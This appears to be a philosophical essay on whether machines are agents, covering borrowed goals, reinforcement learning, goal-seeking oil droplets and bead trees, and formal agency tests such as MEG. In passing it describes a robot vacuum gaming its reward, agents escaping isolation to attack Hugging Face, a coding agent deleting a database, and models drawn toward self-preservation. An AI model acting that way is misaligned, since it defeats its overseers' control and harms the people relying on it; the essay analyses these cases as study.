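1. An agent pursues goals of its own.
2. A machine's final goals come from the people who design or use it.
3. Its sub-goals have no meaning apart from the human aims they serve.
4. So a machine has no goals of its own, and is not an agent.

Suppose a coding agent decides to search a folder for the source of a bug. Nobody told it to search that folder. On this view, though, the search has a point only because an engineer wants the bug fixed, and without that aim the computer is just reading some characters and changing others. People who hold this view can therefore accept that machines form sub-goals nobody assigned and still deny that those sub-goals belong to the machines.

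Marion Korosec-Serfaty, a researcher at the Université du Québec à Montréal, made a similar case at the symposium using Aristotle's distinction between *physis* (nature) and *techne* (craft). Natural things have their own source of purpose, while artefacts get their purposes from someone else. An acorn grows into an oak by itself, but a chair is for sitting on because somebody made it for that. Korosec-Serfaty thinks AI systems are still closer to the chair. She added that human judgement involves more than producing a suitable answer, because the person who makes a judgement can justify it and has to defend it. This second point is about moral agency, and a system can be an agent without being a moral one.

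Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, keep these levels apart. Their basic agency is much like Sebo's minimal agency, and a bacterium has it. Autonomous agency requires much more:

- The agent sets, changes and ranks its own goals.
- It has a real choice between worthwhile options. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later.
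- It can reflect on its values and revise them, and those values are authentically its own instead of the product of manipulation or oppression.

Formosa and colleagues treat moral agency as a further step, and leave open the possibility of a limited artificial kind without consciousness.

Some who hold this view argue that present AI systems lack even basic agency because they work within objectives that people specified in advance. This is the weakest step in their argument. A bacterium didn't choose to value survival either, so an unchosen goal can't be enough to rule out basic agency. They could reply that the bacterium's goal is its own because survival is good for the bacterium. But then agency depends on who benefits from the goal rather than where it came from.

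In Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, the head of Microsoft's AI division describes AI agents as "internally hollow" systems that pursue goals set by humans, and says they must remain so. Insisting on this makes sense only if AI systems could be built differently. Their reliance on goals set by humans would then be a result of how companies build them rather than an inherent property of machines.

### Do people choose their goals?

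One reply is that people get many of their goals from evolution and upbringing and still count as agents. Sebo warns against holding machines to a stricter standard than people in this way.

This reply refutes the simple form of the argument from borrowed goals, because a goal can come from outside and still belong to the one who pursues it. But it doesn't show that a machine's goals are its own. We still need to know how an inherited goal becomes one's own.

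One answer is that we can examine what we inherited and keep it or reject it. Someone raised in a religion can later leave it, or stay for reasons of her own. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values on these systems and they can't critically revise them. If this is right, it's a good reason to deny that they have autonomous agency, but not basic agency, since a dog has basic agency and can't critically revise its values either. Sebo's warning applies here, because we would be holding machines to a stricter standard if we counted the dog as an agent even though it doesn't reflect, but refused to count a machine because it doesn't.

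The warning is much less effective against the three biological conditions, because they apply to every system in the same way: a bacterium's swimming meets them, while a human tremor does not. On this account, an inherited goal is yours if your continued existence, or the way of life you sustain, depends on pursuing it. Hunger, for example, is yours even if evolution gave it to you, because you will starve if you don't act on it.

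Many human goals, however, have little to do with survival. A person can try to finish a crossword when her life doesn't depend on it, and a hunger striker pursues a goal by putting her life at risk. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for such goals by saying that norms can also belong to psychological or cultural forms of life, and that an individual can internalise social norms and then succeed or fail by them. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a philosopher struggling to write a good paper about GPT. His habits, interests and plans support one another and make up an identity that he maintains by acting on them.

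Allowing an agent to take on norms from society makes the account much more plausible for people, but also makes it harder to exclude machines. If a person can take on a norm that came from society, it is unclear why a machine can't take on one that came from its training. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that there must first be an individual to internalise the norm. The dispute then depends entirely on individuality, and the regress argument did not establish that every agent has to create its own boundaries.

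### Goals from reinforcement learning

The philosopher Patrick Butlin offers a more direct reply, arguing that reinforcement learning can give a system goals of its own. In this kind of training, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the actions that led to more reward become more likely. The system learns from the consequences of its actions, as a dog learns that sitting by the table produces scraps. Nobody has to supply the right action for each situation, as they would if the system learned from worked examples.

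Suppose an engineer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for every gram of dust it picks up. The robot might learn to tip its dust onto the carpet and collect it again. Emptying the dust is a sub-goal, but it doesn't serve the engineer's aim or anyone else's. We can explain it only by what the training taught the robot to pursue. So the third premise of the argument from borrowed goals is false as it stands, because a machine can have sub-goals that no human aim explains.

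Objecting that the engineer chose the reward only repeats the point about origins, and evolution "chose" what we find rewarding in a similar sense. A better objection is that the robot gains nothing from the dust and doesn't go hungry when its reward is low. Reinforcement learning can give a system something to pursue without giving it any need to succeed, so Butlin's reply works against the argument from borrowed goals but leaves the biological argument mostly intact.

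Clémence Bergerot, a doctoral researcher at Humboldt University, took a middle position at the symposium. According to Facal's summary, she used almost the same three conditions as Barandiaran and found rudimentary forms of each in reinforcement learning. The learner is distinct from its environment, influences it, and works towards outcomes that its reward marks as better. But designers specify its goals, fix its boundaries and limit what it can do. She concluded that such systems have some degree of agency. This seems right for minimal agency, although anyone who thinks only self-maintaining systems have real norms would say that these systems closely imitate the third condition without meeting it.

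Her conclusion matters for language models too, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly or reasoning steps that another model judges correct. In the design that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, the model stops learning after training and keeps no trace of a conversation except the text fed back into it. Any goals it has would then be more like ingrained habits than lessons it is still learning. They could still be goals, just as the man in *Memento* still knows whom he is hunting even though he can't retain anything new for long.

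### Why denying agency doesn't remove the danger

If no present machine is an agent, as the critics argue, that may be a safety feature, according to Barandiaran and Almendros. A being that creates its own norms can accept other people's commands but is also "open to revolt", so such beings would be both the most powerful assistants and the most dangerous. Their argument is reassuring about one route to loss of control, but a system with nothing at stake might still work around an obstacle, including a human one, because doing so helps it finish a task.

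It offers no protection against accidents. In a conversation, the person can ignore a wrong answer and ask again. When a system works alone, its errors can build on one another. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a system that designs and follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and still leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a task takes 50 steps and each has an independent 98% chance of going right, the chance that they all do is

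0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so almost two runs in three contain at least one mistake. A system that checks its own work can do better than this, but it doesn't need goals of its own in order to check.

A system without goals of its own may even be easier to misuse. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse or rebel. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that language automata remove these people from the sources of power. A soldier might refuse to fire on a crowd because he thinks it's wrong. A machine with no norms of its own can't refuse for that reason, and whoever controls its training may be able to remove any refusals its developers built in.

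People can also lose control of systems that are nothing like living agents. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which people had thought were isolated, found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. In the accompanying interview, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that consciousness requires biology, says that such systems can do extraordinary things without being anywhere near conscious. They can also do such things without being agents in the biological sense. The programs that attacked Hugging Face didn't produce or maintain themselves, so they fail the individuality condition.

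Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil treat the lack of agency as a reason for more caution. They argue that if language models merely resemble agents, we should keep fail-safes in place and check what the models produce. If the models were agents like us, we could trust them as active members of society and leave them unsupervised. The advice to keep checks is sensible, but the claim about trust is too generous, because plenty of human agents can't be trusted and we take precautions against some of them.

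Denying that machines are agents makes it clearer who is responsible. If the machine can't answer for what it does, the people who build it, deploy it and give it instructions have to. Barandiaran and Almendros object that calling language models "agency without intelligence" misplaces our agency and responsibility. The people responsible for a machine still have to stay in control of it. Participants at the Montreal symposium doubted that a human supervisor is always enough, since people may gradually stop questioning a system that is usually right. They suggested that responsibility should also extend to the institutions that put the supervisor in that position.

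## Goal-like behaviour in non-living matter

Defenders of biological accounts of agency often cite a bacterium swimming towards food as a very simple agent. Chemists and physicists have made oil droplets and metal beads move in similar ways. These systems are not alive and nobody programmed them, so they show how much goal-like behaviour physics can produce on its own.

"The droplet seeks acid" may just mean that it moves towards acid. If it means more than that, it should lead us to expect something we wouldn't expect from the physical mechanism. One good candidate, suggested by the psychologist William James in 1890, is a detour, in which a system moves away from its goal for a while in order to reach it. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if you put a card in the way they just press against it. Romeo wants to reach Juliet, and if somebody builds a wall between them he climbs it or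 finds another way.

### Oil droplets in a maze

*Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (Lagzi, Soh and colleagues, 2010) reported that oil droplets took the shortest path through a complex maze to a source of acid at one exit. The channels were a millimetre wide and contained an alkaline solution, according to *The Chemotactic Droplet* (2010), a chemistry blog post. The researchers put a gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at one opening and a droplet of mineral oil mixed with a fatty acid at another. The droplet travelled at about a millimetre per second.

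It works roughly like this:

1. Acid spreads from the gel through the channels, so the solution is more acidic nearer the exit.
2. The acidity affects the fatty acid at the droplet's surface, so the surface tension on the side facing the exit differs from the tension on the far side.
3. Liquid flows along a surface from low tension to high, which physicists call the Marangoni effect, and this flow drives the droplet towards the acid.

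The droplet takes the shortest path because the gradient is steepest there. Suppose two routes of lengths L₁ and L₂ join the same two junctions, and L₁ is shorter. The difference in acidity between the junctions, ΔpH, is the same by either route, so the average gradients are

ΔpH / L₁ > ΔpH / L₂.

By the time the droplet sets off, the acid has spread through the maze, and the droplet only has to follow the local gradient. A dead end has little gradient because acid can spread into it but not through it. In *Droplets*, a review of such systems, Hanczyc (2014) compares this movement to a ball rolling down a hill. A slime mould can also solve a maze, but it first explores many paths and then reinforces the one that works.

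Saying that the droplet seeks the exit would lead to wrong predictions, because the droplet should have gone to a dead end if the researchers had put the gel there. Saying that it seeks acid gives the right prediction, but so does the mechanism. We also have no reason to expect the droplet to take a detour. A membrane that let acid through but not oil would probably hold it in place, much as the card holds James's filings.

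Neatorama's *Humans and rats can traverse a maze and so can a drop* (2010) describes a droplet that went astray twice and returned to the right path. This looks more like seeking, but the droplet could do it without noticing a mistake, because a gradient may lead it back out of the wrong channel.

*Surface Rolling Active Magnetic Emulsions* reports more recent work in which droplets containing a magnetic cluster followed a chemical gradient out of a confined space. The leading droplets took the shortest path, but the ones behind had more trouble because they met repellent chemicals that the leaders had left. Describing the droplets as looking for the way out is of limited use here, because it wouldn't lead you to expect this difference.

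Researchers sometimes use mental language for these effects. In an article for UC Santa Barbara about soap pushing dye through a milk-filled maze, Sonia Fernandez quotes a researcher as saying that the added soap "instantly knows the layout of the maze". His explanation is purely physical. Soap-like molecules already in the milk push back harder in dead ends, so the dye takes the path of least resistance.

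This language can cause practical trouble. The American Chemical Society's *Oil droplets can navigate complex maze (w/ Video)* (2010) suggests that drugs might follow a similar gradient to a tumour, since cancer cells are more acidic than other cells. A doctor who thought of such a drug as seeking tumours might forget that it would presumably move towards other acidic parts of the body too.

### Droplets that carry their own fuel

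Lagzi's droplet stops if nobody supplies a gradient. *Chemical basis for minimal cognition* (Hanczyc and Ikegami, 2010) describes a droplet driven by its own chemical reaction. In experiments of this kind, researchers put a drop of nitrobenzene containing oleic anhydride into strongly alkaline water. The oleic anhydride reacts with the water at the droplet's surface, producing soap-like molecules that change the surface tension. If the reaction runs slightly faster on one side, the surface starts to flow, which brings fresh oleic anhydride to the surface and moves the droplet. Since the reaction runs faster in more alkaline water, the droplet moves up a pH gradient, whereas Lagzi's moves down one.

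Hanczyc and Ikegami argued that even this simple system connects sensing with movement, and that cognitive processes may emerge from such feedback. This is better evidence of seeking than the maze, because the droplet moves towards conditions that favour the reaction that moves it.

In *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, the philosophers Brancazio and Meyer reject the comparison between oil droplets and bacteria. A bacterium that follows a chemical gradient is meeting a need, but following a gradient does nothing to maintain an oil droplet. To support this, they compare the waste trails that droplets leave with the slime trails of slime moulds. Both avoid their own trails, which some researchers regard as a simple external memory. A slime mould stops avoiding its trails when it has nowhere new to go, so knowing what it needs helps us predict what it will do. Brancazio and Meyer find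 no such flexibility in the droplet.

Droplets can be useful models of cognition without being cognitive themselves, although the philosopher Patrick McGivern has argued that if they are valuable as minimal models of cognition, they must also be instances of it. Droplets can show, for instance, that following a gradient doesn't require an internal map.

Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, used a computer simulation of a droplet two millimetres across to test whether its movement serves its needs. If the droplet acts to keep itself going, letting it move should help it last longer. But when it had only the fuel it started with, a moving droplet ran out sooner than one that Egbert held still.

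The droplet behaved differently when it could absorb new fuel from the water. Egbert placed the highest concentration of fuel three millimetres from the highest concentration of the other chemical that the reaction needs. The droplet moved back and forth between them and settled somewhere in the middle. When he made the fuel harder to absorb, the droplet settled closer to the fuel. Someone could have predicted this without solving any equations by thinking of the droplet as going after whatever it was short of.

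That is a real advantage of the intentional stance, but it only saves effort, since the equations predict the same thing. They also predict a failure we would not expect if we thought of the droplet as seeking fuel. When Egbert let the droplet use up the chemicals around it, it ran low on fuel, and depleted water separated it from the fuel that remained. It couldn't detect anything at a distance, so it didn't cross the gap.

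Egbert also points out that a drop of oil in water lasts without fuel. Only the combination of the reaction, the flow and the movement can run down. Any needs therefore belong to that combination rather than to the droplet, which is a problem if an agent must be a definite individual.

### Metal beads that draw more current

Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015), in *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*, studied a system even less like a cell: between 10 and 60 chromium beads, each four millimetres wide, in a shallow dish of oil. One electrode hung about four centimetres above the oil and another formed a ring in the dish. At around 26,000 volts the beads began to move and linked into strings. Eventually one string touched the ring, and the beads formed a tree that had swaying branches and could slide as a whole along the ring.

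The shape of the tree varied a lot from trial to trial, but the rate at which it produced entropy came out almost the same. That rate is

Σ = V · I / T,

where V is the voltage, I the current and T the temperature. With 26,000 volts, 50 microamps and a room at 295 kelvin, it is about 4.4 millijoules per kelvin per second. Since the voltage was fixed and the temperature hardly changed, Σ went up only when the current did. "Energy-seeking" here just means moving towards arrangements that carry more current.

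The researchers tested this in several ways:

- They used two plastic gates to confine a tree to a part of the ring where it drew less current. When they opened a gate, the tree moved to where it drew more.
- They tilted the dish by five degrees for five seconds, which shifted the tree to a worse position. It went back once the dish was level.
- They coated part of the ring with a material of high resistance. The tree moved up to the edge of the coating and then backed away.
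- They cut off a section with several branches. The loose beads reattached, sometimes in a different pattern, and the current returned to its earlier level.

The physical effects involved are fairly clear. The voltage makes each bead act like a small electric dipole, so the beads attract one another, and it also stirs the oil. Each movement then changes the field that pushes the other beads. But nobody can calculate the whole motion, and Kondepudi and colleagues say that no theory yet explains why the current rises. Electrical systems don't generally behave this way. When an ordinary resistor heats up under a constant voltage, its resistance increases and the current falls. In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, the physicist Jeremy England proposes, as a hypothesis, a general mechanism for how driven systems organise themselves.

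The goal-like description of the bead tree lets us predict things that nobody can derive from the mechanism. On the view that a system is an agent once other explanations become infeasible, the tree would be a candidate. But a plain physical rule, "the tree tends to move to where the current is higher", gives the same predictions. Chemists use a similar rule when they say that a closed system ends up with the least free energy, whatever path it takes.

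The word "seeks" would add something to that rule if the tree made detours, but the experiments suggest that it doesn't. Kondepudi and colleagues arranged 20 beads into several small trees, which draw less current than a single large one. When they tilted the dish and broke the trees up, the beads tended to form longer ones. They conclude that the system can get stuck in a poorer arrangement until something disturbs it. This gives us no reason to think the tree has a goal, though it doesn't rule one out, since people get stuck too.

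### A test based on information processing

All these systems look more purposeful from the outside than they do once we know how they work. In the preprint *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (November 2025), Kagan, Earp and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is therefore a poor guide to agency. They propose looking at how a system transforms the information it receives, whatever the system is made of.

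- **Class I** systems react without memory: R(t) = α(t) · I(t) + ε(t). The factor α can drift, but it doesn't depend on the input. Simple reflexes belong here, and so does a Rube Goldberg machine, however elaborate.
- **Class II** systems can have memory, but a fixed rule 𝒯 governs how they respond: R(t) = 𝒯[I(t)] + ε(t). One example is an ideal memristor, a circuit component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before.
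- **Class III** systems also change the rule as a result of their own activity: Rₜ = 𝒯ₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, where 𝒯ₜ₊₁ = 𝒢(𝒯ₜ, Rₜ).

Kagan and colleagues hold that a system must be Class III to be an agent, but they don't claim that this is sufficient. The requirement rules out ideal memristors and thermostats, although thermostats have a minimal degree of agency on Dung's account.

To show the difference, they simulated a memristor that adjusts its sensitivity according to its recent activity. They fed it a repeating signal and plotted output against input. An ideal memristor traced the same loop each time, while the adaptive one's loop gradually shifted because the same input no longer had the same effect.

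The classification is less firm than the formulas suggest. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. This hardly matters, since neither class can contain agents. The line between Class II and Class III is a more serious problem because it depends on what we count as the rule. If we treat 𝒯 as part of the system's internal state, then 𝒢 is a fixed rule for updating that state, and the system belongs in Class II.

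The bead tree's shape affects the current, and the electrical forces change its shape. If the shape is a state, the tree's rule is the laws of physics, which are fixed, so the tree can't be an agent. If the shape is the rule by which the tree responds to the voltage, the tree may qualify as one. A language model with fixed weights raises the same question, because the growing text of a conversation changes how it responds to the next prompt. Floridi and Sanders could accept both answers, each at its own level of abstraction. Kagan and colleagues want agency to be an objective feature of the system, so they need a principled way to choose between the answers.

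### Speed bumps and blackouts

Some writers think looking for a threshold is a mistake. The French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour, in *Reassembling the Social* (2005), counted anything that makes a difference to an outcome as an actor. In other work, he used the example of a speed bump. A driver who would ignore a sign slows down to protect the car's suspension, so any explanation of the slow traffic has to include the bump.

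Jane Bennett, an American political theorist, extended this idea in *Vibrant Matter* (2010). One of her examples was the 2003 blackout, which cut off power to about 50 million people in North America. She attributed it to a shifting group that included power lines, a brush fire, the behaviour of the current, energy companies and the laws that deregulated them, and she thought agency belonged to the group as a whole. She also thought a little anthropomorphism was worth risking because it makes people notice what materials do.

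Taylor's objection to the feedback account, that it makes purpose too common to mean much, can also be raised here. The anthropologist Alf Hornborg added a political objection in *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017). He argued that only living things have purposes, and that treating artefacts as agents hides the people behind them. For example, a factory machine may seem productive by itself when it depends on cheap labour and raw materials from elsewhere.

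The best reply to Hornborg is that Latour never said a speed bump wants anything. The two could agree on every fact about the street and disagree only about whether to call the bump an agent. Paying attention to the bump also need not hide the people responsible for it, since asking how it got there leads to the council that ordered it.

Even so, Hornborg's wording is better. We lose nothing by saying "the bump has consequences" instead of "the bump is an actor", and we avoid suggesting a purpose that Latour himself would deny. Hornborg's objection is less convincing as a general claim about machines. A speed bump does the same thing whatever the driver does, but a coding agent tries something else when its first attempt fails, and the word "consequences" doesn't capture that difference.

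### Why permissive accounts are not alarming

In Latour's sense, an agent is anything that makes a difference, even a doormat. Agents of this kind are everywhere and most are harmless, so the fact that a system is such an agent doesn't show that it is a threat.

The bead tree behaves as if it had goals, but it does not resist being switched off. It moves towards energy, avoids places where it would get less and repairs itself after damage. A program with those traits would alarm people who worry about AI. Yet the tree falls apart when someone turns off the voltage, and nothing in its behaviour makes the switch harder to reach. The most dangerous thing on the laboratory bench is probably the high-voltage supply, which does not seek energy.

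Latour's use of "actor" is reassuring, but it covers everything, so we can't use it to tell one case from another. Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's database. Following Latour, we would list the agent, the database, the engineer who gave the instruction and the missing backup, and that list could help prevent another accident. But we would also want to know whether the agent would have found another way to delete the files if someone had blocked its first attempt, and we can't learn that by calling everything on the list an actor.

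## Formal tests for telling agents from other systems

If you block a coding agent's first route to a goal and it finds another, that is some evidence that it was pursuing the goal. Computer scientists have developed calculations that use observations like this to produce a probability, a yes-or-no answer, or a score. Most of these start from Dennett's intentional stance, but they require an exact definition of the alternative to a goal-seeker, which a philosopher can leave vague.

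### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A device follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent has a goal and mostly picks the actions that are best for reaching it. Each explanation makes the observed behaviour more or less probable, and Bayes' rule converts this into a probability that the system is an agent:

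P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) · P(agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) · P(agent) + P(behaviour | device) · P(device)].

P(agent) is the prior, or how probable we thought it was that the system is an agent before we saw what it did.

Here is an invented example. A small robot has found its way out of a maze, but we suspect that it only follows a fixed routine, so we set P(agent) at 0.1. We rearrange the walls four times, and the robot gets out every time. Suppose an agent would get out of each new maze with probability 0.9 and a device with probability 0.25. Four successes then have a probability of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 for an agent and 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.0039 for a device, so the new probability that the robot is an agent is

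0.1 × 0.656 / (0.1 × 0.656 + 0.9 × 0.0039) ≈ 0.95.

This result depends heavily on the figure of 0.25. Suppose a device that keeps to the left-hand wall would succeed in 80% of such mazes. The probability of four successes from a device is then 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, and the answer drops from 0.95 to about 0.15. The robot's behaviour is the same in both calculations, but we are now comparing it with a better device. A high probability therefore means that a goal explains the behaviour better than the devices we considered, which may not include the right one.

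Orseau and colleagues gave the agent and device explanations a prior of one half each and tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. Each device chooses its next move from the previous move and the kind of square ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The table gives −ln P for several paths, where P is the probability of the path under each explanation. A lower number means a better explanation.

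| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

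The straight path to the magenta balloon is over 900 times more probable if the system is an agent than if it isn't. Even the slow route to the blue balloon is classified as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach without aiming for it.

Other results depend on which explanations the researchers allowed. Avoiding walls was not one of the four available goals, so the method could not explain the triangle that turns at walls as an agent trying to avoid them. The triangle that heads for two balloons in turn counts as an agent only because the researchers let agents change goals. Without that allowance, the agent explanation scores 92.1 and the device explanation scores better. The method rates the random path as 92% likely to come from a device, even though both explanations fit it badly, because it has no option for "neither".

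The comparison also explains why the thermostat is hard to classify. "If it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple, so neither description is clearly better. A program can also look like an agent without planning. One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, can choose strong moves from the current board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

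### Changing what actions do

A robot that has memorised the best route through one maze looks just like a robot that is trying to get out. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a test based only on what a system actually does can mistake lucky behaviour for purposeful behaviour. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a plumber trying to block the pipe would fetch a bigger plug.

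They illustrate the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The causal diagram is

D → X → U,

where D is the mouse's choice of left or right, X is the square it ends up in, and U is whether it gets the cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

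pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. To find out whether it chooses right for the sake of the cheese, we can change the world and give it enough trials to notice:

1. Move the cheese so that q = 0.1. Left now has the 70% chance, so a mouse that wants the cheese should switch.
2. Put the cheese back and make the ice worse, so that p = 0.25. The mouse should now choose left in order to slide right.
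3. Arrange things so that the mouse's position makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese. It should stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means.
4. Arrange things so that its choice makes no difference to its position. It should stop responding to where the cheese is. If it still responds, something other than the effects of its choice is changing its behaviour.

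Kenton and colleagues prove that tests like these correctly identify decisions and goals under demanding assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and are aware of every change. A real mouse could want the cheese and still fail the test because it was frightened or hadn't noticed that the ice was different.

A thermostat by itself doesn't qualify as an agent because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If we rewire the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because its policy no longer changes.

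That verdict is less clear for a coding agent. If somebody changes the "save" command so that it deletes the file, the agent may notice that the file is missing and use a different command, even though its weights haven't changed. Whether that counts as a new policy depends on how we describe the system, as it did with Kagan and colleagues' classes of information processing.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

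The intervention test gives a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A system scores highly for a goal if assuming that it pursues the goal helps us predict what it does. In slightly simplified notation,

MEG_U(π) = max_m E_π [ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here U is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the system is assumed to want it, and π is the system's policy. At each decision the system observes s and chooses d from n options. The model m predicts those choices on the assumption that the system pursues U with a given level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. We try every level of skill and keep the model that predicts best. The second logarithm is the score we would get by guessing at random, which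 we subtract.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. Tasks with more decisions allow higher scores, so we can't directly compare scores from short and long tasks.

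MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows towards it. With a single goal square, the best policy scored 37.8. When they extended the goal to three squares, its score fell to 16.8, though it rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for it.

When the algorithm instead searched for whichever goal best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy was heading for the nearest goal squares, and a goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better than the goal it was optimal for. So the goal that best predicts a system's behaviour can differ from the one its designers specified.

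The score also can't always separate a final goal from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system must score at least as highly for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, if a coding agent's edits affect the engineer's approval only by making the tests pass, the agent will score at least as highly for passing the tests as for getting approval, whichever is its final goal.

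Like the other tests, MEG depends on what we choose to measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the "goal" can be a preference for its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little from scoring a language model against the text it produces. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them into different surroundings. The researchers suggest combining the score with interventions like those in the mouse test.

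Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the problems are more fundamental. In their example, a maze contains no cheese, so wandering about is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. This isn't a strong objection, because the score is then 0, which is correct when assuming that cheese is the goal doesn't help us predict anything.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely we describe goals is harder to answer. A mouse that walks towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and we can predict the same steps from any of these goals. We could separate some of them by offering different food, but there will always be another distinction we haven't tested. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing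 or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a practical problem for AI agents that work alongside people and one another.

Some researchers conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. The premise seems right, but the conclusion is too strong, because two people who test a system in the same maze, with the same data and the same list of possible goals, will get the same score.

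### Does the answer depend on the frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any verdict about agency depends on choices like these, which together make up a "reference frame". They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' account, and find a choice behind each part of it:

- **The system's boundary:** If someone is holding a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
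- **The source of its actions:** Whether a causal diagram contains an agent can depend on which variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge.
- **Its goals:** We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it's a rock.
- **Its ability to adapt:** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

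Some formal definitions are so broad that they hardly distinguish an agent from its surroundings. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from past events to the probabilities of its next action, and an environment as a function from past events to the probabilities of the agent's next observation. Swapping actions and observations turns every environment into an agent, and vice versa. We could then call a room an agent that acts on its thermostat by getting colder. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which considers only a system's external behaviour, there are also generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent.

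Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they have not yet formally defined a frame or proved their claim. Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of an objective feature of the system.

This doesn't follow. A passenger on a train is motionless relative to her seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both are facts about her. Agency could be relative in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have a formula for converting speeds from one frame to another, and nobody has one for agency. But Abel and colleagues go too far when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They themselves suggest predictive power as one way to choose. Assuming that the rock wants to convince us it's a rock doesn't help us predict anything, which is a good reason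 to reject that frame.

Newer definitions make some of these choices explicit. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent as something that can keep itself within safe limits, remains recognisable as the same object, and can take actions that affect the outside world. Each condition is relative to a stated way of observing the system and a stated period, and comparisons are valid only if these match. This is a reasonable response to Abel and colleagues, much like specifying that a speed is measured relative to the ground.

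*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) measures how close a system comes to an ideal agent that balances curiosity with empowerment, which is roughly the ability to influence what happens next. The paper reports that this model accounts for self-preservation and resource acquisition. But if the ideal agent values influence by definition, it's unsurprising that systems resembling it seek influence, and this doesn't show that agents in general do.

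### Whose goals, and are they harmful?

The balloon experiments show that these tests reveal little about whose goal a system is pursuing. The experimenter could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so the tests could rate a path as almost certainly an agent's even if only the experimenter wanted the balloon. The same path would get the same probability if a programmer had written the goal into the triangle or if the triangle had learned it in training.

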